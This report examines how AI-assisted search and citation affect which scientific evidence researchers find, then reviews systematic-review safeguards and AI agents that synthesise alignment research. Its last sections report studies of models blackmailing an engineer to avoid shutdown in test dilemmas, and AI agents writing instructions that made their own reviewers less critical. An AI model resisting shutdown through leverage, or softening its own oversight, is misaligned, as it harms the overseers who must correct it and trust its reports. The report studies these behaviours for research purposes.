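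These results don't measure the effects of AI-assisted literature search. The papers' most common AI methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which sort and simplify data, and convolutional neural networks, which are common in image analysis. Language models are also among the top fifteen. A biologist who classifies cells with a neural network counts as an AI user, but one who finds every reference with Elicit counts only if the paper's title or abstract suggests AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss AI use that authors don't mention. Most of the study period also came before language models were in general use, and they call their analysis of the latest years preliminary.

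The most likely cause they identified also has little to do with search. AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's original impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. The study could not establish that AI use caused the narrowing. If it did, it was probably because scientists chose problems that suit their methods. That could reduce the number of contrary studies carried out, and a better search tool could not recover studies that were never done.

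### Reading and citing after Bing Chat

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, come closer to the question of search, because they had records of what people opened. Their data cover 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a large preprint server, and include the site that sent each reader there. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, the first widely used search tool built on a language model. Kusumegi and colleagues compared readers who came from Bing with readers who came from Google, before and after the release:

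effect = (change among Bing readers) − (change among Google readers)

Subtracting the change among Google readers removes trends that affected both groups, such as a rush of new papers on a popular subject. After the release, Bing readers opened books 26.3 per cent more often than they would have if their visits to books had changed at the same rate as those of Google readers. The median age of the papers Bing readers opened fell by 0.18 years, and these papers had fewer citations than those they opened before.

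The comparison depends on Google readers being a good guide to what Bing readers would have done without the chat feature. If the publicity around Bing Chat drew a different kind of reader to Bing, some of the change would come from a change in who was searching. The records show which site a reader came from, but not whether the reader used the chat.

Kusumegi and colleagues looked at reference lists, using 2.1 million preprints from three servers and 101.6 million citations. They treated an author as having adopted a language model from the first abstract whose wording looked partly machine-written. They compared each adopter's references before and after that point with those of similar non-adopters.

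| | Change among adopters |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of citing books | 11.9% higher |
| Age of cited work | 0.379 years younger |
| Citation impact of cited work | 2.34% lower |

The rise in citations to books was not statistically significant on one of the three servers. The shifts towards younger and less-cited references overlap, since younger papers have had less time to collect citations. Still, if language models were pushing authors towards the most famous papers, the citation impact of their references should have risen, but it fell slightly.

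Kusumegi and colleagues measure whether authors use a language model for writing, not for searching. An author may polish an abstract with ChatGPT but find papers in the usual way, or search with ChatGPT but write without it. Kusumegi and colleagues state that they do not identify causes, that authors who choose to adopt a model may differ from those who don't, and that they probably miss authors who heavily edit the model's text. Their data end in June 2024, before advanced reasoning models and deep-research agents became available.

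The end date may matter a good deal. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), four of whom were also on Kusumegi's team, checked 111 million references for titles that don't exist. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, which they think may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

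When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than the researchers named in matched real references. Invented references are a sign that an author accepted a model's suggestions without checking, so Zhao and colleagues also examined the genuine references in the same papers. These leaned towards prominent researchers too, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It does not directly contradict the earlier result from Kusumegi and colleagues, because the two studies examined different groups and used different measures. Kusumegi and colleagues studied everyone whose writing looked machine-assisted and measured how often the papers in their reference lists had been cited. Zhao and colleagues studied the least careful users and measured the standing of the researchers they cited. A well-known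 scientist's new, barely cited paper would count as obscure by the first measure and prominent by the second.

In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers with signs of AI-assisted writing each covered fewer topics and lay closer to the centre of those topics, but they also had longer reference lists that drew on a more varied set of topics. Feng and colleagues caution that longer, more varied lists can contain citations that have little to do with the argument.

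*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) reports a less favourable trend. Papers that scored higher for AI-assisted writing tended to cite a wider range of fields, but this link weakened substantially after 2023. These papers also tended to have less concentrated references, and that link weakened too. The change is hard to interpret because few scientists used language models to write before 2023, so the early scores probably reflect writing style more than AI use.

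### References that language models suggest

Researchers can avoid guessing who used AI by asking a model for references and looking at what it chooses. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models strongly favoured highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models in four fields and checked which of their references were real. The median genuine reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in those fields.

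That comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also favour well-known papers. A fairer comparison sets each model's citations against those a person chose at the same place in the same paper. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, did this with 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed each sentence containing a citation, gave the model the sentences before and after it, the section heading and the paper's title, and asked it to write a replacement citing the same number of real papers. All the papers appeared after the six models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the original citations.

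Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 to 17.2 per cent for the models. When the human sentence was contrasting, the models' replacement was also contrasting in only 35 to 51 per cent of cases, and it supported the cited work in 13 to 31 per cent. The reverse change, from support to contrast, happened in 4 to 8 per cent of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this pattern, so better retrieval alone would probably not fix it.

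Popularity bias also depended on the purpose of the citation. When a sentence endorsed earlier work, models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting sentences, where some models chose less-cited papers than humans did. But the papers models cited there were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans cited. The age gap persisted when Liu and colleagues looked only at papers old enough for the models to know.

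The models cited more broadly than people in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, and no model exceeded 1.6 per cent. A researcher who takes suggestions from a model may therefore find work from outside her circle, though it is likely to be older and better known than what she would have found herself.

The shortage of contrasting sentences does not show a shortage of counter-evidence, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues' definition of contrasting includes citations of any competing method or baseline that a paper improves on, and these are routine in language technology. Their labelling model also used only the text of the sentence, without information about which paper it cited, so the label describes the author's tone and not what the cited paper found.

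Models may also share preferences unrelated to fame. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies the titles and abstracts of real papers on one machine-learning technique. They invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Each prompt showed 30 papers drawn at random from 120, and the model could cite at most ten.

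The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of the citations, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected if the models had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared about 30 times. With a one-in-three chance of selection each time, the probability of a paper going uncited would be about five in a million.

Eight experts who chose from the same lists showed no comparable preference. This evidence is limited because one person did most of the work on 53 prompts, and pooling choices from a few people can hide individual preferences. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as closely as models from the same company. Combining several models in the best proportions still left 55 per cent of the excess concentration. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first, as is a second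 literature tool that relies on the same database.

The result depended on limiting how many papers the models could cite. In trial runs with no limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. A shared preference is therefore most likely to matter in summaries with room for only a few references. Alemohammad and colleagues studied one subject and did not record what the neglected papers had concluded, so it is unclear whether the preference works against dissent.

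### Different measures and a missing one

These studies seem to disagree mostly because they identify AI use in different ways and measure different things.

| Study | Sign of AI use | Narrower | Broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods in the title or abstract | Spread of papers, links between them | Spread of the papers citing each AI paper |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Visits from Bing, machine-like abstracts | None reported | Books, younger and less-cited papers |
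| Zhao and colleagues | Invented references | Credit to prominent authors | None reported |
| Feng and colleagues | Machine-like abstracts | Topics in each paper | Topics of the references |
| Liu and colleagues | Models write the citations | Critical sentences, famous papers | Authors outside one's own circle |

Studies have interpreted a shift to more recent papers in opposite ways. Evans treated it as a sign that scholars were forgetting older ideas, while Kusumegi and colleagues treated a similar shift as a sign that authors were looking beyond the established classics. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the right one depends on whether the newer papers replace rarely cited older papers or the same few famous ones.

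None of the studies of AI use measured whether published papers cite opposing results less often. A reference list could look broad by the measures in the table and still cite only one side. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they tested models filling gaps in other people's papers, and authors who use a model can reject its suggestions.

Their data on the human authors provide some indirect evidence. People's contrasting citations went to papers that were on average 2.25 years old with 322 citations, while their supporting citations went to papers that averaged 2.93 years old with 583 citations. If disagreement tends to involve younger and less-cited work, a tool that favours older, famous papers would make it harder to find, while the changes that Kusumegi and colleagues saw would make it easier. This is a guess based on one discipline, where many of the contrasting citations are to rival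 methods rather than contrary findings.

Greenberg's method could test the question directly. Researchers would choose several disputed claims, classify the experimental papers on each as supporting or contradicting, and compare how often AI-assisted and other papers cite each kind. They would need to compare papers written at the same time, since the balance of evidence changes as studies accumulate. They would also need claims with many recent papers on both sides. In the β amyloid network, only about 13 of the 214 citations went to contrary data, too few to detect any but a very large difference between AI-assisted and other papers.

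## Safeguards from systematic review and how well they work

Most papers and narrative reviews follow no rules about what to cite, so leaving the contrary β amyloid papers out of a reference list broke none. Systematic review adds such rules. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering researchers who use generative AI in reviews, explains that medical researchers developed the method because experts' reviews suffered from personal bias and gaps in knowledge. The controls in systematic review are expensive, and Kitchenham and colleagues believe that they make it more likely that somebody will catch a mistake, not that they guarantee a reliable review. Each control acts on only some of the four links between a first question and a one-sided list.

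### A protocol and a neutral question

A protocol sets out the question, the search and the inclusion rules before anyone starts searching. It mainly breaks the steering link, because once the phone researcher has fixed her search terms, the papers she likes can't change what she looks for next. It also limits her freedom to choose which papers to keep, since she wrote the rules before she knew which results they would include.

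Reviewers sometimes change their planned outcomes after seeing trial results. Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias due to changes in specified outcomes during the systematic review process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols and found that 64 had changed at least one outcome. In 28 cases the lead author could recall why the main outcome had changed, and in eight of those the team had already seen results from individual trials. The study looked at outcomes rather than searches, but it could detect these changes only because the reviews had protocols.

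A protocol also fixes the searcher's framing, which can stop her from learning. Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, traced the sources of their own review of how innovations spread through health services and found that the search defined in the protocol had supplied only 30 per cent of them. A sensible compromise is to let the search change but record every change, and Kitchenham and colleagues ask reviewers to report any departure from the plan.

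Reviewers usually state the question as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). The phone researcher would write "teenagers", "using a phone in bed", "not using one" and "time taken to fall asleep". This weakens the query link, because a colleague who expected no harm would write the same four entries. The wording still matters. In the *Chained Prompting* experiment, describing the same elements differently raised recall.

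A PICO question leaves open whether phones help or harm sleep, but it still treats phones as the cause. Phones are the intervention and sleep is the outcome, so a strict screener could reject P4, the clinic paper in which bad sleep came first, because it answers a different question. To include P4, she would need a second question with sleep as the cause, and she would write one only if she already suspected that bad sleep might lead to phone use.

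### Boolean searches in several databases

A Boolean (AND/OR) search breaks the ranking link because it returns every matching record, without similarity scores or a top-k cut-off. If the researcher adds "pre-sleep arousal" to her list of alternatives, the search returns P4 and all its neighbours, however little they resemble her other papers. Without that phrase, it may miss them all, though a search by meaning might still find them. Stockholm University's *AI-assisted Literature Search* explains that searching by meaning sometimes misses exact matches, so running both kinds of search is better than running either alone.

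The evidence for thorough searching is strong. In Lau and Golder's comparison, the original teams' searches had more than twice Elicit's recall. Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, examined 58 reviews and found that 16 per cent of the included references were each found in only one database. A combination of four databases (Embase, MEDLINE, Web of Science and Google Scholar) found 98.3 per cent of all the included references.

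The main drawback of these safeguards is the time they take. Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses medicines for the country's health systems, reports that the search tasks for a systematic review take a specialist 30 hours on average, with a range from 2 to 219. Someone then has to read the results, which in Lau and Golder's comparison meant reading about 13 records for every relevant one.

Searching with several AI tools is no substitute for searching several databases, because the tools may draw on the same index. When the agency inventoried 51 search tools in late 2023, it found nine that drew on Semantic Scholar and nine that drew on Crossref, another open index. It excluded eight because it could not work out what they searched. Some developers advertised how many articles their tools covered without giving the articles' dates or subjects.

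Reviewers can test a query with little effort by checking whether it finds papers they already know to be relevant. Kitchenham and colleagues did this for a rapid review that searched only Scopus. Their first search found all 13 papers on their list, and their second search, before they narrowed it, found all 18 on a longer list. The test catches badly built queries. But the people who write the query usually also compile the list, so a school of thought they have never heard of will be missing from both.

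### Citation tracking

Citation tracking means going through the papers that a known paper cites (backwards) and those that cite it (forwards). It bypasses the query and the ranker, so a searcher can keep papers the tool has not shown her. A single reference can lead her to P4, even if P4 shares no vocabulary with the known paper.

Citation searching also finds enough studies to justify the extra screening. In the *BibliZap* evaluation, it recovered many studies that the database query had missed and added about 500 records to screen. Greenhalgh and Peacock found 51 per cent of their sources by following up references and similar leads, more than by any other method.

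However, citation tracking depends on whom authors choose to cite. In Greenberg's β amyloid network, 94 per cent of the key citations went to supportive papers. A reader following those citations at random would need to follow 49 to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one contrary paper (0.94^49 ≈ 0.048).

A reviewer who lists every citation does better than that reader, because the list includes papers cited once as well as papers cited a hundred times. A tool that ranks the tracked papers by their number of links and shows only the top ones removes this advantage. Forward tracking also helps, because scientists who dispute a claim will normally cite it. If sleep clinics and media researchers never cite one another's work, however, neither backward nor forward tracking will lead from one group to the other, and the phone researcher needs another database query.

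### Two screeners

A second screener provides a check on the researcher's own choice of what to keep. In their joint statement for Cochrane and three other review organisations, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a single screener wrongly excludes a relevant study at about 13 per cent. If two screeners made such mistakes independently, and a paper stayed in whenever either of them wanted it, the pair would miss 0.13², or about 1.7 per cent, of relevant studies.

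Two screeners sometimes make the same mistake, and this is most likely when they share an assumption. Two colleagues who wrote the criteria together may both reject a paper that reverses the cause and effect they assumed. A second screener from another field would probably catch more of these papers than one from the same laboratory.

Double screening also doubles the reading, so some teams use software as one of the two screeners. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, repeated a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer this way. The software's recall on abstracts was between 82 and 87 per cent. It flagged 251 abstracts, compared with the 89 kept by the conventional team, but missed four eligible ones. At the full-text stage, the researchers counted a paper as included only if the software found a passage for every criterion,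 and it identified 17 of the 61 relevant papers.

Software with this record can safely add papers to a review but not remove them. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) encourages using AI to add papers, with one person screening and the AI re-examining what that person rejected. If the AI wrongly flags a paper, someone spends a minute reading it, whereas if the AI wrongly excluded a paper, the review could lose it permanently.

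Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the software. In Byrne and colleagues' software-fault collection, so few records were relevant that a program that rejected everything would be 99 per cent accurate. Kitchenham and colleagues describe an evaluation on 9,695 articles in which the most accurate model missed 63.3 per cent of the relevant studies. The model that scored best on a measure giving extra weight to missed studies overlooked 5.8 per cent.

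### A search that others can repeat

Publishing the search lets a reader find out which of the four links failed, though it doesn't break any of them. Librarians and methodologists published a checklist for this, PRISMA-S, in 2021. According to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, a checklist for reviews that use AI as a tool, PRISMA-trAIce, followed in December 2025. Filling in a checklist takes little effort, but many teams leave out details as basic as their stopping rule.

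Reporting an AI search is harder because the search may be impossible to repeat. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that providers can change filters and hidden instructions daily, or even hourly, without notice. Stockholm University's *Searching with AI* adds that users typically see only a subset of the results and cannot verify what the service has excluded. A researcher can save her prompt and the whole list she received, which shows readers what she saw but not what the tool left out.

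### Choosing varied results

Software can also weaken the ranking link. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance in 1998. It fills a list one paper at a time, and at each step picks the paper d with the highest value of

score(d) = λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here q is the query, s is any paper already on the list, and "max" takes the closest of them. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary ranking, and lower values penalise a paper more for resembling one already chosen.

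In the four-paper example, feedback moved the query to (1.66, 0.53, 0) and pushed P4 from third place to fourth. With λ = 0.7, the new rule picks P1 and then P2. For third place it compares

P3: 0.7 × 0.815 − 0.3 × 0.960 = 0.28

P4: 0.7 × 0.762 − 0.3 × 0.768 = 0.30

P4 ranks third, ahead of P3, because P3 is nearly a copy of P2. If there were two hundred papers at P3's position, P4 would still rank third instead of 203rd, because all two hundred would receive the same penalty.

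The weight can be too high or too low. Above about 0.78, P3 takes third place again. At 0.4, every remaining paper on the topic would score below zero, so a paper at (0, 0, 1), which uses the clinic's vocabulary but has nothing to do with phones or teenagers' sleep, would come second with a score of zero.

Maximal marginal relevance can also rank contrary papers lower, because it measures similarity with embeddings that may barely distinguish a claim from its denial. If a paper reporting harm had exactly P1's coordinates and were selected first, P1, the refutation, would count as a repeat. At λ = 0.5 it would score zero, and P2 and P3, which both report harm, would narrowly overtake it. The rule therefore helps contrary papers whose vocabulary differs from the searcher's, but it can hurt those that share it. To avoid this, a tool would have to classify what each paper found and penalise repeated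 findings instead of repeated wording.

### Sampling the unread papers and changing the model

A reviewer who has stopped reading a ranked list can draw a random sample from the unread papers to estimate how many relevant ones remain. If a sample of n papers contains no relevant papers, she can be 95 per cent confident that the share of relevant papers among the unread is below about 3/n.

Sampling the unread records gives little assurance about recall in a small literature. Under the strictest stopping rule applied to Byrne and colleagues' results, a screener finds 47 relevant papers and leaves 4,892 records unread, one of them relevant. A random sample of 200 unread records would very probably contain nothing relevant. She could then be 95 per cent sure that less than 1.5 per cent of the unread records were relevant, but that still allows 73 missed papers and a recall as low as 39 per cent.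 To be 95 per cent sure that recall was at least 95 per cent, she would have to rule out three or more missed papers, which means reading about 3,090 of the unread records, or 63 per cent.

Sampling works much better in large collections. A legal team that has found 100,000 relevant documents and left a million unread could sample 3,000 of the unread ones. If none of those were relevant, the team could have missed about 1,000 at most, and recall would be at least 99 per cent.

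Even in a small review, a random sample can turn up a paper that the ranker would have ranked low, because random selection doesn't depend on vocabulary. If the researcher found P4 this way and marked it relevant, feedback would move the clinic's other papers up the ranking too.

Another remedy is to change the model when relevant papers stop appearing. The screener keeps her labels, trains a different model on them and reads the top of its list. Byrne and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, because the position of their hardest paper depended mainly on the model. Replacing the method of turning text into numbers should help more than replacing the classifier, which mattered less in their results. Swapping one chatbot for another may help less, because models from different companies agreed closely on what to cite in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment.

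### What official guidance asks of AI searches

Flemyng and colleagues wrote their statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews in health, social policy and environmental science. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review. They must justify it in the protocol, keep people in charge and report any tool that makes or suggests judgements. The statement's examples of such judgements include whether a study is eligible and how strong the evidence is, but not which papers a search returns. It has no separate rule for AI searches.

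The four organisations support a more detailed set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), whose third version appeared in March 2026. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by a company that sells review software, reports that RAISE accepts AI searches for scoping a subject or supplementing a conventional search, and that it calls the stopping criteria for ranked screening "largely overconfident". The company stresses that this is its own interpretation.

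In the slide presentation *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, James Thomas, who led the writing of RAISE, and Hair recommend testing a search tool against a reference set of records. They also recommend that a person verify any help that generative AI gives in formulating the question or translating the query. These are the right steps to check because the searcher's framing enters there, but a person who shares that framing may well approve the query. Griffith University's *Responsible use of generative AI in systematic reviews* (2026) treats brainstorming search terms as a minor task, although one missing term could cause the phone researcher to miss the whole insomnia literature.

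Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for how good a tool must be, as Cochrane's *Right tool, right job* acknowledges. Cochrane's trial of AI tools, CESAR, covers roughly 15 review updates. Cochrane will drop a tool if its estimated screening sensitivity is below 80 per cent, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95 per cent. These limits give every study equal weight. In the earlier example of forty papers, ten of them contrary, a tool with 95 per cent recall could miss two papers. If both were contrary, its recall of the counter-evidence would be 80 per cent.

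GUEST's 51 recommendations leave out the initial literature search because it depends on databases outside researchers' control. Kitchenham and colleagues think that AI help with research questions and search terms may not need formal validation if reviewers report it and take responsibility for the result. But they warn that language models may favour the most commonly reported outcomes and ignore minority opinions.

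Neither the joint statement nor GUEST includes an instruction to search for results that oppose the reviewer's hypothesis, and these accounts of RAISE don't mention one. Traditional reviewers could reasonably do without it because a search that finds nearly everything will also find opposing results, but a partial AI search may miss them. Such an instruction would be easy to add, and an instruction to look for counter-evidence restored much of the accuracy that several search agents lost because of a user's wrong guess.

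### Fast searches for exploratory work

Thirty hours of searching and two readers for every abstract are too much for someone who only wants to know what a field argues about. A fast, partial search may serve her better, since she needs only one good paper from each side. Suppose a tool has the 39.5 per cent recall that Lau and Golder measured for Elicit, and an opposing school has published four papers. If the tool missed papers at random, it would find at least one of the four 87 per cent of the time, or at least one of ten 99 per cent of the time. She could then track citations from the paper she had found.

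Professional searchers use relevance feedback themselves. To keep up with new AI tools, the staff of Canada's Drug Agency put ten known articles into a Semantic Scholar folder, screened the weekly recommendations and added the useful ones to the folder. They also consulted two curated lists of tools and a Danish library's project files, so they didn't rely on the recommendations alone.

The 87 per cent figure assumes that the search misses papers at random. If all four opposing papers use another field's vocabulary, a search in the researcher's own words might find none of them. Lahlou and colleagues showed how the selection of papers can affect a review. They gave one language model the same prompt with two selections, one chosen by the model and one by the researchers, which overlapped by only 20 per cent. The review of the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while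 the review of the researchers' selection was critical and attentive to power, although nobody had asked for either. The researchers could tell the difference because they knew the field. Newcomers gain the most from a fast search but are the least able to notice what it has left out.

A reviewer can broaden a partial search and keep most of its speed by running a second quick search using the terms of a neighbouring field. An hour on that second search will probably teach the reviewer more than another hour further down the first list. A partial search isn't enough to say what most studies find or how large an effect is, because those claims also depend on the papers the reviewer hasn't seen.

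## AI systems that synthesise alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to find out when they don't. *Alignment*, the AI company Anthropic's page about its own team, divides the work into two parts. One is developing methods and data for training the company's Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the other is testing whether the models stay that way in a wide range of circumstances.

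The field moves quickly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of models has shifted to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A careful systematic review can take that long, so researchers have a strong reason to let an AI system do the reading.

### What laboratories are automating

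Some literature review already happens inside automated research projects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to fix, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and kept adjusting the method to improve the model's scores on public safety tests.

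Across ten failures, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also tried starting the agents from human researchers' ideas, but this did not improve the final scores. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, two agents could reach equally good methods after reading quite different papers, so we can't tell from the scores what each agent missed.

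The safety tests expose a bad method whatever the agent has read, which is partly why Chen and colleagues picked measurable failures. They cite Bowkis and others, who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks where only fallible human judgement can catch its errors. Summarising a literature is such a task, since no score drops when a summary omits a contrary result.

### When the next search starts from a summary

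A person who presses "more like this" gives the tool the papers she kept. A search agent that works alone for many steps may carry forward its own notes instead, because it can hold only a limited amount of text at once. One round might go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into several queries.
2. It opens some of the results.
3. It writes a summary of what it has read.
4. It rereads the summary, decides what is missing and writes the next queries.

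In these systems, one model chooses the queries, picks what to open, writes the summary and decides when to stop, so nobody with different assumptions looks at the evidence along the way. Agents in the search experiments lost counter-evidence when retrieving, opening and weighing documents. An agent can also lose it when summarising, even after reading and understanding it.

The original question also has less influence on the search when an agent plans from its summary, because the agent keeps the question only as well as the summary states it. Rocchio's formula keeps the old query at full weight, so it still affects the next list of results. Moving away from the original question could correct a poor first framing, or replace it with the assumptions of whichever papers the agent read first.

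Small losses add up over several rounds. As an invented example, suppose an agent rewrites its summary after each round, and each rewrite has an 85 per cent chance of keeping the sentence about one contrary study. The chance that the sentence survives five rewrites is 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent. A finding shared by eight papers will probably turn up again in the next results even if a summary drops it, so the losses fall mainly on findings that few papers report. An agent can avoid the problem by storing every finding outside the summary, with its source and stance, as ProClaim did in the test on biology claims.

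An agent can also ask a second agent to check its work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one researcher's impression that when AI systems launched their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to much less critical reviews. Reviews seemed more reliable, at least for fairly straightforward work, when the researcher asked for criticism directly and told the reviewer not to trust existing write-ups. Users can easily act on this by writing the reviewer's instructions themselves.

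### Posts, preprints and company reports

Much alignment research never appears in a journal. Nanda, Smith and their co-authors (2025) announced a change in the strategy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a broad survey of the field, lists that post alongside research papers among Google DeepMind's outputs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a new method in *Circuits Updates*, a series whose results readers are asked to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some of the points in the series will probably never become papers.

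A tool that searches only an index of academic papers may therefore miss part of the field, however well it ranks results. An agent that searches the whole web can find the posts, but it must then decide how much weight to give each one. A summary can make a preliminary remark look as well supported as a thoroughly tested result.

Negative results may be especially likely to appear informally. The same survey lists a progress update in which Google DeepMind's team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and gave the method lower priority. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post on the company's research blog, presents what it calls early negative results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a positive result on a similar technique in *Model Spec Midtraining*, and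 released a paper and code along with their blog post. Three examples can't establish a pattern, and plenty of positive results also appear only on blogs. But if negative results appear less often as papers, a search limited to papers would miss a larger share of the counter-evidence than of the supporting evidence.

The last two examples also show how vocabulary varies. Both teams trained a model on documents about how AI systems behave or should behave, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and both call this "midtraining". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same technique "synthetic document fine-tuning". Li's team and Kutasov's team each taught a model a document that sets out how it should act, but Li's team calls it a "Model Spec" and Kutasov's team calls it a "constitution". Three people worked on both projects, and the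 two posts came out three days apart, so terms can differ even when research groups overlap.

Few completed reviews exist for measuring an alignment tool's recall. The audits of Elicit and other tools used Cochrane reviews and published meta-analyses, whose teams had tried to find every eligible study. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 items for Google DeepMind under the heading "Some outputs", so the list may be incomplete, and a fifteenth item returned by a tool could be either an error or a relevant item the list left out. The entry also groups work by laboratory, so it doesn't show which findings support or contradict a particular claim.

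Some evidence becomes public late or never. Outsiders can read the forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) only because its author decided to publish a version of a document written for Anthropic staff about a month earlier.

Withheld evidence can make the public record misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose a company publishes a report on the risks of its models but leaves out several cases in which its monitoring missed bad behaviour. An agent that found and correctly summarised every public document would overestimate the monitoring. Better searching can't fix this, though if the company disclosed in the report that it had left something out, a good summary would mention it.

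### Does alignment training generalise?

Training generalises if its effects carry over to situations unlike those in the training data. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need to know whether alignment training generalises. Published answers differ, sometimes within one article.

Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down an unethical shortcut much like those in the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this data. However, training on cases like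 those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

A later training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. It was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like cases but reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much. It also gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of such documents lasted through later training.

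OpenAI got a different result when it trained a model on documents about misaligned AI. The model became less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. The effect also did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where training on documents about well-aligned AI gave much the same scores.

Li and colleagues found that two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec they had learned about earlier. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

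The table illustrates how the wording of a query could lead an agent to draw different conclusions from these works. Nobody ran these searches, and the summaries are made up.

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| First query | "evidence that alignment training generalises" | "evidence that alignment training fails to generalise" |
| Works the agent opens | Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI, Lindsey, Kutasov and colleagues |
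| Finding it takes from Kutasov's team | Advice conversations also improved audit scores | Test-like cases did not improve audit scores |
| Summary | Alignment training carries over when it teaches reasons | Alignment training fixes the tested behaviour and little else |
| Next query | "teaching language models ethical principles" | "why safety fine-tuning has narrow effects" |

Each summary is based on real findings, and *Teaching Claude Why* appears in both lists, but each agent used a different half of it. An audit that counted papers would record the paper as found in both cases and miss this difference. Here, stance belongs to individual findings, so a measure of recall by stance would have to count findings instead of papers.

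The two searches might not diverge this much in practice. All five works concern the same subject, so a tool that ranks by topical similarity could return all of them for either query. When Huang and colleagues searched for scientific claims, the share of contradicting papers in their system's results was close to the share in the reference list. Summaries can also include both negative and positive results. A forum digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, reports that training on scenarios like the test suppressed the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment on held-out audits, then describes the training that did generalise.

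Divergence seems more likely in the second round. An agent that had read only Kutasov's post might next search for "synthetic document fine-tuning", and a keyword search for that phrase could miss OpenAI's negative result, which uses the word "midtraining". That result would be like P4 in the four-paper example, which is relevant but disagrees and uses different words. An embedding search would be more likely to connect the two terms, as would an agent that had also read Li's post.

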